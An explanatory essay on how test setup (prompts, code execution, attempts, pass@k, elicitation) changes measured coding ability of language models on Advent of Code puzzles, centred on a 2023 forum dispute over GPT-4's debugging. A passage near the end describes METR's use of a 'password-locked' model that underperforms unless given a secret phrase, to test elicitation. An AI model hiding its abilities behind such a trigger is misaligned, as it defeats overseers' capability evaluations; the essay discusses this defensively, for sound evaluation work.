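# Testing Coding Models on Advent of Code Puzzles: How the Test Setup Changes Measured Ability

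## Advent of Code puzzles and how a model is tested on them

Advent of Code is a series of small programming puzzles that Eric Wastl has published every December since 2015. New puzzles appear daily, as in an Advent calendar, and anyone can solve them in any programming language. According to the event's *About* page (Wastl, 2026), people use them for interview practice, for university coursework or to race each other. Since 2022, people have also used them to test how well language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, write and correct programs.

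The results are hard to compare. The same model can look unable to debug (find and fix mistakes in a program) in one test and quite able to in another. Much depends on how the request is worded, whether the model can run code, whether it uses the puzzle's worked examples, and how many attempts and how much time it gets.

### What a puzzle contains

The opening puzzle of the current event, Advent of Code's *Day 1* (2026), has the usual parts. It begins with a story in which bad weather has grounded the Elves' planes and the participant must fetch supplies by train. Several paragraphs in, the story gives a rule, which is to find the three most common ID numbers in a list and multiply them together. The puzzle then provides an *example test case*, a small worked input with its answer. Here the input is a list of 21 numbers in which 76, 57 and 43 are the most common, so the answer is 186276.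 The participant applies the same rule to the *puzzle input*, a much longer data file, and submits the resulting number.

Participants submit only an answer, not their code, and the website tells them whether it is right. Everyone reads the same story, but participants receive different inputs (Cauteruccio, Corradini and Virgili, 2024, *Characterizing Information Shared by Participants to Coding Challenges*), so another participant's answer is generally no use. A right answer earns a star and reveals a second part, which usually applies a harder rule to the same input.

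Examples vary in how much detail they give. In Advent of Code's *Day 2* (2026), where a robot travels along coloured waypoints, the first example lists the distance covered at every step, and three others give only totals. A programmer whose total is wrong on the first example can use the list to find the step where the program went wrong. Wastl gives similar advice to anyone who is stuck: run the program on the examples, re-read the description if the answers differ, and if the examples pass but the real answer is still wrong, build more small cases and check them by hand. A model can follow all of these steps only if the tester gives it the tools that a person has on an ordinary computer.

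### The changes of 2025 and the creator's position on AI

The event ran for 25 days each year through 2024. Since 2025 it has run for 12, from December 1st to 12th (Scala Center, *Join us for the Advent of Code 2025*, 2025). Wastl says he shortened it because building the puzzles takes a lot of free time and a change was due after ten years.

Wastl removed the global leaderboard, a public ranking of the fastest solvers, at the same time. *ChatGPT does Advent of Code 2023*, an amateur's account of a test run that December, reports that ChatGPT users reached the top on several days in 2022, and that Wastl then barred them from submitting until the leaderboard was full but had no way to enforce the ban. Cassel (2025), in *2025's 'Advent of Code; Event Chooses Tradition Over AI*, presents the removal as a step against AI use. That may be part of the reason, but Wastl lists only stress, attacks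 on the site and participants who wrongly concluded that they were bad programmers.

Wastl says people should not use AI to solve the puzzles, and compares it to sending a friend to the gym on your behalf. Wastl also says the design takes no account of what AI can or cannot solve, so nobody has tuned the puzzles to suit models or to trip them up. Some participants suspected in 2023 that the wording was meant to foil ChatGPT, but Wastl denied it. Wastl asks people not to republish puzzle texts or inputs. A tester who respects this can release prompts and programs but not the complete test, which makes it harder for others to repeat the test exactly.

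### Why testers chose these puzzles

*ChatGPT does Advent of Code 2023* called the event "as close to the perfect benchmark as you can get". The puzzles were new, so a model could not have memorised the solutions. They got harder through the month, so testers could see where a model stopped solving them. A computer science graduate could solve nearly all of them in a couple of hours each, which gave a human standard for comparison. Marking by exact answer also makes the test easy to run, because no judge has to read the code.

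Novelty is the strongest of these advantages, but it is temporary, because solutions posted online can enter the training data of later models. This is called *contamination*, and it makes results from different years harder to compare.

Difficulty rises only roughly from day to day. Cauteruccio and colleagues counted the people who posted solutions on Reddit in 2019–2021 and found fewer than a third as many on the last days as on the first. They attribute the drop to harder puzzles, though fatigue and the approach of Christmas would have a similar effect. Wastl claims only a general upward trend, and the 2023 tester found day 9 of that year very easy. The day on which a model gets stuck is therefore a crude measure of its ability.

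One drawback of exact marking is that a program one character away from correct scores zero, the same as nonsense. A 12-day event also has at most 24 stars, so each star changes the score by about four percentage points, and a model that fails the first part of a puzzle normally fails the second too.

The puzzles have also become easy for current systems. In December 2024 the software consultancy Scott Logic (2024) reported that OpenAI's o1-mini had solved all but one part of the first six days' puzzles. A year later a coding agent solved all 12 days by itself, as described in *Advent of Slop* (2025), which Claude wrote for the programmer Armin Ronacher's blog. On the second day of the 2026 event Sigurdsson (2026), in *Code like a Viking*, called solving it "way too easy now with AI". So a full score now does little to distinguish the best models. The puzzles remain a convenient small case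 for studying how test conditions affect results, and the older failures are still worth examining for this.

### A toy puzzle with a bug

Real puzzles are too long to use as a running example, so here is an invented one. Elves load parcels onto a sledge in the order given. The sledge holds a total weight of 100, and every parcel weighs less than that. When the next parcel does not fit, the Elves start a new trip. How many trips do they need? For weights 60, 40 and 80, the answer is 2, because the first two parcels fill the sledge exactly and the third goes on the second trip.

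A correct program in the language Python is short:

```python
trips, load = 1, 0
for w in weights:
    if load + w > 100:
        trips += 1
        load = 0
    load += w
print(trips)
```

If a model writes `>=` instead of `>`, the program also starts a new trip when the load would be exactly 100. It sends the 40 on a second trip and the 80 on a third, and prints 3.

The faulty program runs without an error and gives the right answer on many inputs. With weights 60, 30 and 80, both versions print 2 because no load comes to exactly 100. They also agree on 60, 40 and 30, where the first two weights total 100, because the faulty program moves the 40 to the second trip and the 30 still fits beside it. Running the example with 60, 40 and 80 exposes the mistake.

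### One test, step by step

When a tester gives the sledge puzzle to a model, software called the *harness*, or scaffold, passes messages, code and results between the model and its environment. In the simplest tests, a person does this by copying and pasting. The test has five steps, and the tester has decisions to make at each. *ChatGPT does Advent of Code 2023*, which tested GPT-4, shows that even an informal trial requires many such decisions.

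1. The tester writes the prompt. It can contain the whole puzzle or only the rule, one part or both, and the puzzle input or just the example. It can tell the model to check its program against the example, or leave that out. The 2023 tester cut the story by hand, which was a small help to the model, and asked for a Python program that reads its input from a file.
2. The model produces a program. The tester has chosen the model, perhaps a *reasoning model*, which has been through training to work at length on a problem before answering, and has set how long it may work. The tester also decides whether the model has a *code interpreter*, a tool with which it can run code and read the output before it commits to an answer.
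3. The tester or the harness runs the program on the puzzle input. Somebody must set a time limit and decide what to do about trivial slips. The 2023 tester corrected small syntax mistakes and allowed 15 minutes. That is generous, since Wastl promises that every puzzle has a solution that finishes within 15 seconds on ten-year-old hardware. Under a tight limit, a slow program fails even if its logic is right.
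4. The tester compares the output with the right answer, which comes either from the website or from a solution the tester already trusts. If the program prints the right number among other text, the tester has to rule on whether that counts.
5. The tester stops, or sends something back. Any result of running the program that reaches the model is *execution feedback*: an error message, printed values, or the bare verdict "wrong". The tester can then ask for *repair*, a change to the failed program in the light of the feedback, or for *resampling*, a new program written without reference to the failed one. In 2023 the tester passed on error messages, answered wrong results with a request to add debugging output, gave up on a puzzle after three failures, and planned to end the whole experiment after four days in a row without a solved first part.

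An *agent* is a model in a harness that lets it choose its own next step, such as running code or opening a file. In the usual loop, as Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Beyond Pass@k*, the agent reads the task, makes a plan, calls tools, observes the results, and repeats until it judges the work finished or runs out of budget. The model, rather than the tester, then makes many of the decisions in steps 3 to 5, but the tester still picks the tools, the budget and the scoring rule.

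The *setup* is everything in the test apart from the model and the puzzles. It can change the result, as with the sledge bug. A tester who runs the faulty program once, on an input where the bug matters, records a failure. If the tester instead lets the model run the program on the example first, the program outputs 3 where the puzzle gives 2, and the model may well correct the comparison sign and pass.

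### Performance, capability and elicitation

The first of those testers measured *performance*, which is what a model did in a particular test. *Capability* is what a model can do under stated conditions and a stated budget. The recorded failure is good evidence about one attempt with no feedback, but it reveals very little about what the model would do after seeing the wrong example output.

*Elicitation* covers the choices of prompt, tools, budget and procedure that a tester makes to get a model to show what it can do. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies, recommends scoring every model the same way but allows prompts and settings to vary with the purpose of the test. Testers should hold them constant to learn whether one prompt suits a model. To learn what a model is capable of, they need to find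 the conditions in which it performs best, because a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about its abilities.

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's score under a given setup and its score under the best setup found for it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that there will always be some further way to improve a model's score, so elicitation has no natural end point. As a practical compromise, METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed doing some basic elicitation, examining the failures that remain, and treating separately those that a little more work would probably fix. A wrong comparison sign looks like one of these fixable failures.

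Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, argue that a capability claim without its setup is a claim about a testing configuration. This seems right for most of the informal Advent of Code results. How much it matters in a given case depends on *sensitivity*, meaning how much a score changes when the setup changes but the model and puzzles stay the same. Even a seemingly minor change can have a large effect. Jiang and colleagues ran one model on ten programming tasks under two system prompts (standing instructions that come before the task) that differed only in the name given to the agent, and the scores were 0.988 and 0.793. The experiment was small, with eight runs per task.

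### pass@k

The number of attempts is one part of the setup with a standard measure of its own. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* independently generated programs is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by generating *n* programs for a puzzle, where *n* is at least *k*, and counting the number *c* that are correct:

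$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of *k* programs that contain no correct one. Suppose a model writes ten sledge programs and three are correct. Ten programs form 45 pairs, and 21 contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The tester averages pass@*k* over all the puzzles in a set.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) includes a proof that computing 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ from the observed success rate *p* gives a result that is too low on average whenever *k* is above 1. Here, with *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 2, this shortcut gives 0.51. The proper formula, however, is undefined if any puzzle has fewer than *k* attempts.

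The choice of *k* can greatly change a model's measured score. Chen and colleagues reported that Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, solved 28.8% of 164 short problems with one program each and 70.2% with a hundred. They also point out that pass@k is equivalent to having the best of the *k* programs picked by a judge who already knows which ones work. In Advent of Code, the website can serve as that judge by checking submitted answers. Without such a check, a programmer would need another way to tell which of the hundred programs was right.

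The formula also requires the attempts to be independent, and Jiang and colleagues show how misleading the results are when they aren't. If a tester enters the number of unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) as *n*, a single program that passes four of ten gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes two of five gets a perfect 1. Retries within a conversation also break the assumption, because each new attempt is influenced by the failed program and error message before it. The 2023 tester allowed three failures per puzzle, so those results measure a mixture of first attempts and repair rather than pass@3.

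## Whether failing to debug shows an inability to debug

The tester who gave GPT-4 the December 2023 puzzles described its debugging skills as "completely non-existent" in *ChatGPT vs Advent of Code*, a thread on the discussion forum The Motte. Another forum user then retried some of the failed puzzles with a different prompt and saw what looked very much like debugging. Both used GPT-4 on the same puzzles, so their disagreement is largely about what can be concluded from a failed test.

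### The experiment of December 2023

The tester used GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, without a code interpreter. GPT-4 wrote Python programs, and the tester ran them by hand and reported what happened. The tester gave GPT-4 the puzzle text, including its example, but not the puzzle input.

The prompts were the same every day. The first began "Write a python program to solve the following problem", and a request for another program for the second part followed a correct answer. If the answer was wrong, the standard reply was that there seemed to be a bug and "can you add some debug output to the program", meaning extra printed lines that show the program's internal values as it runs.

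In 12 days, GPT-4 solved 7 of the 24 parts. It solved both parts on days 2 and 4, and only the first part on days 1, 5 and 8. On the other seven days it failed the first part and so was not given the second. In total, it attempted 17 parts and failed ten. The run stopped after day 12 because GPT-4 had solved nothing since day 8.

The tester did not expect perfect programs, since most people cannot solve these puzzles without mistakes either. The tester asked for debug output to see whether GPT-4 would track down its mistakes, and reported that it never did. When there was an error, GPT-4 rewrote whole functions or, more often, the entire program. The tester concluded that GPT-4 had probably not learned to program at all, because it had access to the same textbooks as human programmers but had not picked up debugging, which people learn without lessons. In the tester's view, it lacked a "world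 model", a logical understanding of what its own code was doing.

The write-up also compares these results with GPT-4 in ChatGPT Plus, where the model had a code interpreter and could open the puzzle input as an attached file. The tester did not subscribe to ChatGPT Plus and took these results from videos by the YouTuber Martin Zikmund. In that setup, the model finished days 2, 4, 6 and 9 on its own. The tester thought the gain probably came from seeing the input, better standing instructions and more rounds of running code, but the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered.

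Hints make the results even harder to use as evidence of debugging ability. Zikmund mostly left ChatGPT Plus alone, but on a few occasions either debugged its program or explained how to solve the puzzle. The model got the second part of day 8 only after Zikmund told it the solution, and it needed a big hint for the first part of day 11. Zikmund flagged these cases and left them out of the count of four, which was right because a corrected program is no evidence that the model could have found the bug when a person found it first.

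### SnapDragon's reply

In the same thread, a user called SnapDragon objected that the conclusion about debugging was too strong. SnapDragon argued that fixed prompts and strict rules put the model at a disadvantage compared with a person, who is free to play around with a puzzle.

SnapDragon gave GPT-4 the day 3 puzzle and told it at the start to brainstorm, iterate and "think step by step". SnapDragon then followed the model's instructions and acted as its link to the puzzle website. GPT-4 went through possible mistakes in its program, found two errors, and got part one right on its third try. It then solved part two without trouble. GPT-4 used no debug output and never checked its program against the worked example, which SnapDragon had deliberately not mentioned.

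On day 7, SnapDragon adjusted the prompt slightly and let the model use a code interpreter by itself. The model corrected its mistake on part one and succeeded on the second try. On part two it made a series of changes, some with diagnostic output, but never found the bug. It also failed day 10, where it printed debug output but, SnapDragon thought, misread it. SnapDragon posted the day 10 transcript to avoid reporting only successes, and also disclosed an extra exchange in which the model proposed sensible test cases and then "failed pretty hilariously" at working through them by hand.

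The table covers the seven days on which the fixed prompts earned no star.

| Day | GPT-4 through the API, fixed prompts | ChatGPT Plus, run by Zikmund | GPT-4, run by SnapDragon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Failed | Failed | Solved both parts |
| 6 | Failed | Solved both parts | Not tried |
| 7 | Failed | No success noted | Solved part 1 only |
| 9 | Failed | Solved both parts | Not tried |
| 10 | Failed | No success noted | Failed |
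| 11 | Failed | Part 1, with a big hint | Not tried |
| 12 | Failed | No success noted | Not tried |

SnapDragon's successes came on the third and second tries, so both would have fit within the original limit of three failures. Allowing more attempts therefore does not obviously explain them, although a model with a code interpreter can run its code several times before it answers. The interpreter does not obviously explain the day 3 success either, because Zikmund's ChatGPT Plus had one and failed that day. The remaining possible explanations are the opening instructions, the freer conversation, or luck.

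The Day 7 puzzle asks for a ranking of card hands under rules similar to poker's but not the same. The original tester reported that GPT-4 kept writing a solution for real poker, and guessed that it had seen too much poker in training. The tester also told another commenter that even a reminder about the tie-breaking rule did not help. SnapDragon's GPT-4 got that part right on its second try. The tester had tried to explain why the model could not solve the puzzle, but a few days of forum discussion turned up a setup in which it could.

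### The repeat in 2024

The same tester repeated the experiment the following December in *LLMs do Advent of Code 2024*, this time using SnapDragon's prompt with small changes. The tester told the model that it would get the puzzle and the input data, asked it to think step by step, and said it could hand over code at any time and would get back the result, including any debug output. The tester offered to deal with the website but added, "I won't help you think about the problem".

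Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished 15 of the 24 two-part days (day 25 has only one part). OpenAI's GPT-4o finished 11 through the API, or 14 counting the days that ChatGPT Plus solved for Zikmund. Over the first 12 days, Claude solved 23 of 24 parts and GPT-4o solved 17, while GPT-4 had solved 7 the year before. GPT-4o also debugged its own code on day 5, when it struggled with part one, rewrote its program to include debug print statements, and eventually worked out the answer. The tester conceded that the previous year's complaint no longer held.

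The prompt may not explain the difference, because the model and the year's puzzles had also changed, and the tester thought the 2024 puzzles felt much easier. The repeat doesn't show what the GPT-4 of 2023 would have done with the freer prompt, or whether GPT-4o would have debugged under the old one. Nobody in either thread ran one model on one set of puzzles with both prompts, which would have isolated the prompt's effect.

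The freer, conversational prompt did not fix every error. Day 15 resembled Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, and both models kept applying Sokoban's rule against pushing more than one box at a time, which is not in the puzzle. This looks like the poker mistake again, and it persisted despite the changes of prompt and model.

### The argument from failure to inability

The 2023 verdict on debugging rests on a short argument:

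1. The tester asked GPT-4 to debug its program.
2. GPT-4 rewrote the program instead.
3. A model able to debug would have debugged when asked.
4. Therefore GPT-4 cannot debug.

The conclusion does follow from the premises, so the question is whether they are true.

Premise 1 is true of only some failures. When a program crashed, the tester routinely passed on the error message without asking GPT-4 to look for the cause. When a program printed a wrong number, the tester sent a stock request for one particular technique, without including the number. The tester also didn't explain in the request that they would run the new version and report every line of output, so GPT-4 had to infer this from the words "so we can find what the bug is". A programmer who got the same message from a colleague would probably ask a question or two before starting.

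Premise 2 is a reasonable impression. The tester watched ten parts fail, most of them presumably after several tries, and would have noticed a habit of careful diagnosis. But the write-up does not count rewrites or record how many tries the seven solved parts took, so GPT-4 may have solved some of them by repairing its code. Rewriting is also weak evidence that a model is not debugging. In a text conversation, a model often returns the entire program even if it has changed only two characters, and on day 5 of 2024 GPT-4o rewrote its program to add debug prints. Telling a repair from a fresh start requires comparing the old program with the new one. It seems fair to accept that GPT-4 usually started over, and to leave open how often.

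The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and psychologists have long experience with premises of this kind. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies to machines a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between performance and *competence*, the underlying knowledge that explains an ability. A person or machine can have the knowledge and still perform badly because of obstacles that have little to do with it.

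Firestone's clearest example is about babies, who drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. They might not know, or they might just have poor control of their hands. Psychologists removed the need for hand control by staging small puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. A test that relied on what babies do with toys would have missed this sign that they expect unsupported objects to fall.

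*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses the term *auxiliary oversight* for the mistake of assuming that when a language model fails a task designed to measure an ability, it always lacks that ability. The failure may instead come from auxiliary factors, which lower the score but aren't part of what the test is meant to measure. The paper describes several kinds of auxiliary factor, and each has a plausible counterpart in the Advent of Code tests.

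A model that can debug may still fail because the task makes an extra demand. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy. Models did well on puzzles that continue a pattern of letters, then did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One side took this as evidence that the models lacked the general ability. The other replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which models of that time did badly unless they could run Python. Debugging without a code interpreter makes a similar demand, because the model has to work out what each line would do without running it. GPT-4's poor attempt to work through its own test cases by hand suggests that this demand hindered its debugging.

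The result also depends on how much computation the test allows. A student who gets a sum wrong in their head may get it right with pen and paper. Language models of this type do a limited amount of computation per word, so they can do more before answering if they write out intermediate steps. SnapDragon instructed the model to think step by step first, whereas the fixed prompt of 2023 was a request for a program.

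Millière and Rathkopf also describe interference, in which a network has learned a sound method but a competing process disrupts it. Their evidence comes from small networks that researchers trained on arithmetic and then examined internally. The poker and Sokoban mistakes look like interference, but nobody has examined GPT-4's internals to check, so this is only a guess.

People would run into such obstacles too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies the term *anthropofabulation* to AI research, meaning that a nonhuman is scored against an inflated picture of human ability. The 2023 write-up contrasts GPT-4 with programmers, who normally have a screen, a way to run code and as many tries as they like. Firestone recommends sometimes testing people under the machine's restrictions. In one such experiment, Zhou and Firestone showed people patterns of visual noise that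 image classifiers had confidently labelled as familiar objects. When people had to choose from the classifiers' list of labels, they agreed with the machines more often than chance. The equivalent here would be to give a programmer the puzzle text and a text editor, forbid running any code, and reply to each wrong program with the stock sentence about a bug. Some programmers would do well, but their advantage over GPT-4 would look smaller.

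So premise 3 is doubtful, and the reply to the 2023 test gives direct evidence against it. When given different instructions, GPT-4 found and corrected logical mistakes on two puzzles it had failed before.

SnapDragon's evidence is also seriously limited because it covers only days that had already failed. Retrying a failed puzzle can only improve the score, whatever the prompt, and some of the improvement will be luck. SnapDragon did not rerun the old prompt for comparison or try the new one on days 2 or 4 to see whether it would do worse there. Three days would be too few in any case. These problems undermine any claim that the freer prompt is better in general. They do much less to support the claim that debugging ability is "completely non-existent", because a few real repairs are enough to refute it. The day 3 correction could still have been a lucky rewrite, but this is less likely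 because SnapDragon reports that the model named its two errors before fixing them.

The tester's larger argument, from textbooks to a missing world model, is weaker than the argument about debugging. A commenter in the thread answered that nobody learns to debug from textbooks. People learn by writing code, watching it fail and adding print statements, which they usually delete before publishing. A model trained on published code would therefore have seen few examples of debugging in progress. If that is right, we would expect GPT-4 to seldom start debugging on its own, though it might still debug when prompted in conversation. The two sets of results roughly fit this pattern.

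*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise cautions that passing a single test does not establish a capacity and that failing one does not prove its absence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because unstable output, ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer could have caused it. Neither point is a reason to dismiss a long run of failures under varied conditions. The 2023 test produced a fairly long run of failures, but under only one set of conditions.

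### What it takes to have a capability

A single success or failure does not show whether a model can debug, so we need something more definite. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, begin with an imaginary man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Testing Kevin on one vase settles very little. He may be right because he guessed or had memorised that vase's label, and he may be wrong because the light was bad.

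Harding and Sharadin's definition tries to allow for all of this. A model is able to do X if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds at X when its output is best explained as being directed at X. Background conditions include the prompt and the surrounding software, so they are close to what the previous section called the setup. As shorthand, Harding and Sharadin say that a model whose output is directed at X is "trying" to do X, without meaning that it has intentions.

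They propose a practical test for trying. The output should change when someone alters the input in a way that matters to X, and stay the same when the alteration is irrelevant. To apply this to debugging, a tester could take the sledge program from the previous section, which has `>=` where it needs `>`, and replace that bug with another, such as starting the count of trips at 0. A model that is trying to debug should now make a different correction. If the tester only renames the variable `load`, the correction should stay the same in substance. A model that discards the failed program and writes a new one from the puzzle text will produce much the same thing whichever bug was there, so by this test it is resampling rather than trying to debug.

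Harding and Sharadin's procedure runs a model on many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards every output that was not an attempt at the task being tested, and judges ability on the rest. If GPT-4 really did start from scratch each time, as the tester says, its rewrites were not attempts at debugging, and the procedure would discard them. The rewrites would then give little support to the 2023 verdict, because they show what GPT-4 tended to do under that setup but almost nothing about what it could do.

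The better evidence against GPT-4 is in SnapDragon's reply. On the second part of day 7 and on day 10, the model printed diagnostic values and tried to use them, which looks like a real attempt to debug, but it still failed. It did find its mistakes on the first parts of days 3 and 7. Two successes in four cases is not reliable debugging, though four cases are far too few to estimate a rate.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's chance of success within a computing budget, from tasks where the chance is effectively zero, through a region of high variance, to tasks the model solves reliably. Describing GPT-4's debugging ability as "completely non-existent" places it at the bottom of this range, but SnapDragon's transcripts suggest it belongs in the middle, at least for puzzles of this difficulty.

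Harding and Sharadin recognize that discarding non-attempts can be taken too far. They consider a model trained so effectively that no prompt ever gets it to try to write hate speech. Most people would say that this model had lost the ability, even if it would succeed if it tried. Similarly, a model that started from scratch under every possible setup would be useless as a debugger. Harding and Sharadin also advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, because few questions then remain to judge it by. It therefore makes sense to report how often a model attempts to debug as well as how often its attempts succeed.

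Other definitions would judge the same results differently. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses average performance across a range of prompts, where Harding and Sharadin need only one set of conditions that works. Leaving out some of its notation, a model has the capability if

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(q,p)\,] \geq \tau$$

Here *m*(*q*, *p*) is the score on question *q* under prompt *p*, the average runs over a set of similar questions *Q* and a set of prompts *P*, and *τ* is a baseline that the average must clearly exceed. Small changes in wording should also have little effect on the score.

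Suppose a model repairs 10% of its bugs under a terse prompt and 70% under a conversational one. Its average is 40%, so with a baseline of 50% it lacks the capability under this definition. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, it has the capability if 70% counts as reliable. The average is a better guide for someone who will type whatever comes to mind, and the best case is a better guide for someone willing to look for a good prompt. Both sides can accept the two percentages, so little disagreement remains once the claim includes the conditions. The previous section therefore defined capability relative to stated conditions and a stated budget.

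### The objection that any failure can be excused

SnapDragon wrote that GPT-4 might have failed to use debug output as requested either because it was incapable or because the tester was not prompting it right. A sceptic can fairly object that no finite number of failures would rule out the second explanation, since the tester could always try another prompt. If a defender responds to every failure by claiming that the model can debug in some other setup, that claim no longer depends on the evidence.

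The objection is correct about the unlimited claim, but it is weaker against specific excuses, because these can be tested. If a model failed because it could not run code, it should improve when it gets a code interpreter. If it failed because nobody told it that it would see the output, adding a sentence to the prompt that says so should help. SnapDragon's excuse was fairly specific, and it passed the test on day 3, half passed on day 7 and failed on day 10.

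It becomes reasonable to conclude that an ability is missing once specific other explanations for the failure have been ruled out. Firestone gives the example of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised among humans. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but that might be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught Nim American Sign Language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Because the failure persisted without the obvious obstacle, Firestone thinks we can more safely conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. The 2023 experiment stopped before taking the equivalent step of removing the obvious obstacle and testing again.

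Failing under ten varied setups is much stronger evidence that a model can't debug than failing thirty times under one setup, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a tester starts out thinking it equally likely that no reasonable setup will get the model to debug and that three in ten will do so dependably. The tester then tries setups at random. After one setup fails, the probability that none works rises from 50% to only 59%. After ten different setups fail, it is 97%. The starting numbers are invented and real setups are not random draws, but the main conclusion also holds for other starting numbers.

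A search also needs limits on what a setup may include, because any model can "debug" if the prompt contains the corrected program. Harding and Sharadin exclude such cases because a model that repeats what it was given is not trying to do the task. Commenters on The Motte debated how much help is fair. One thought that expecting a model to succeed without guidance was like expecting a riderless horse to win a race. Another replied that if many people believe riderless horses can win, the way to test it is to put one on the track. Both have a point, and the useful distinction seems to be between help with the test, such as telling a model that it can run code and will see the results, and help with the puzzle, such as telling it the solution to the second part of day 8. Zikmund deserves part of the credit for the star earned with that solution.

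METR's compromise, mentioned in the previous section, is a bounded search of this kind. Testers improve the setup on a set of practice tasks, then sort the failures on separate test tasks into three types. *Spurious* failures, such as a truncated prompt or a model submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left, have an easy fix that would work for nearly all tasks. Testers should repair these or count the run as a success. *Real* failures, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. They count as failures if an honest effort on the practice tasks has not removed them. *Tradeoffs* are easy to correct in one setting, but the correction might do harm in another. Testers may either fix these during the test or work on them in the practice tasks and count any that remain as failures.

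Two of METR's examples of tradeoffs resemble behavior in the 2023 write-up: writing a large block of code all at once instead of building and testing it in steps, and giving up on an approach too easily when the model could have tried to fix its mistakes. METR would therefore not have counted the rewriting habit as a real failure until someone had made a reasonable attempt to train or prompt the model out of it. METR's minimum setup also includes step-by-step reasoning and a command line whose output the model can see, but the API test had no such command line. METR also treats poor results on fairly easy tasks as a possible sign of bad elicitation, and GPT-4 had failed days 7 and 9, which the tester considered simple.

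At the end of the procedure, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. This declaration is METR's main protection against endless excuses. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score, and if it succeeds, it has shown that the first team elicited the model's ability badly. METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Since such a model is known to have the ability, this tests whether the testers' search is good enough to find it.

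METR also warns that the protocol may overestimate a model if testers wrongly treat some failures as spurious, and it describes its categories as informed guesses, not confirmed by experiment. It interprets failures generously partly because it is concerned with dangerous abilities, and others might steal or modify a model and then put more work into it than the testers did. Other questions call for different amounts of effort. A programmer deciding in 2023 whether to rely on GPT-4 for fixing code would have cared about what it did after a sensible prompt and a few minutes of conversation. The Motte results were more useful for that decision than results from a month of expert tuning would have been, provided that nobody took them as the limit of the model's ability.

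The smaller the elicitation gap, the more strongly a failure to debug suggests an inability to debug. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) sort the available improvements into tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, selection among several solutions, and the generation of extra training data. They found that different techniques help on different tasks, so it is hard to give the gap a single size.

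METR (2024) measured how training and the harness affected GPT-4's success rate on 195 tasks, including the first parts of days 1 to 9 of Advent of Code 2023. In a simple harness with tools for running commands and Python, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. The June 2023 version succeeded on 30% in the same harness. METR then improved the prompts, added tools, and had the model propose eight actions at every step, with a second model choosing the best. The score rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two publicly available harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

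These figures suggest that mistakes in the setup can easily make a competently trained model look worse, while even deliberate effort is unlikely to make it look much better. "You prompted it wrong" is therefore a reasonable reply when a model fails in an untested setup, but a weak one after a skilled team has spent weeks on the problem. METR cautions that its estimate could be off in either direction, and it gives no separate result for the Advent of Code tasks. The extra 8 points also don't include the effect of letting a model run its own code, which matters most for the 2023 dispute. Even METR's simplest agent could run its code and read the output, whereas the GPT-4 that supposedly could not debug had to ask a person to do it.

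## What counts as debugging

The two testers on The Motte disagreed partly because they counted different things as debugging. The first wanted GPT-4 to use debug output. SnapDragon saw it correct its day 3 program without debug output, and wrote in *ChatGPT does Advent of Code 2023* that this "sure seems like debugging to me".

### Four steps

Debugging means finding and correcting a fault in an existing program. It takes four steps, which the sledge program with `>=` in place of `>` shows on a small scale:

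1. Notice the fault. The programmer runs the program on the example weights 60, 40 and 80 and gets 3, but the puzzle gives 2.
2. Locate it. Printing `load` as each parcel arrives gives 60 when the 40 comes up. The total would be exactly 100, which the sledge can hold, and yet the program starts a new trip. The comparison must be wrong.
3. Change the code, here from `>=` to `>`.
4. Check the change. The program now prints 2 on the example. A careful programmer also tries another input, such as four parcels of 50, which need 2 trips and for which the faulty program printed 4.

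The last step is easy to skip, but a wrong change can pass the example. Suppose a model keeps `>=` and starts the count of trips at 0 instead of 1. The program then correctly prints 2 for 60, 40 and 80, but it prints 1 for 60, 30 and 80, when the right answer is 2.

Testers differ in how many of these steps they leave to the model. When the Advent of Code website rejects an answer, the model doesn't have to notice the error itself. A failing test case with its expected output reveals the error and also helps the model locate it. Two valid debugging tests can therefore give the same model very different scores.

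### Resampling, rewriting and self-correction

Resampling does not involve locating a bug. A model that gets the sledge puzzle again, without its failed program, may well write `>` this time and solve the puzzle, but the bug in the first program is still undiagnosed.

A model that rewrites the whole program may be repairing the old version or starting over, and you can only tell which by comparing the two versions. Some models hardly change the old version. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) showed small coding models their own failed programs and asked for another attempt. The models produced nearly the same program in 33–68% of these retries, compared with 2–14% when they started from the puzzle alone.

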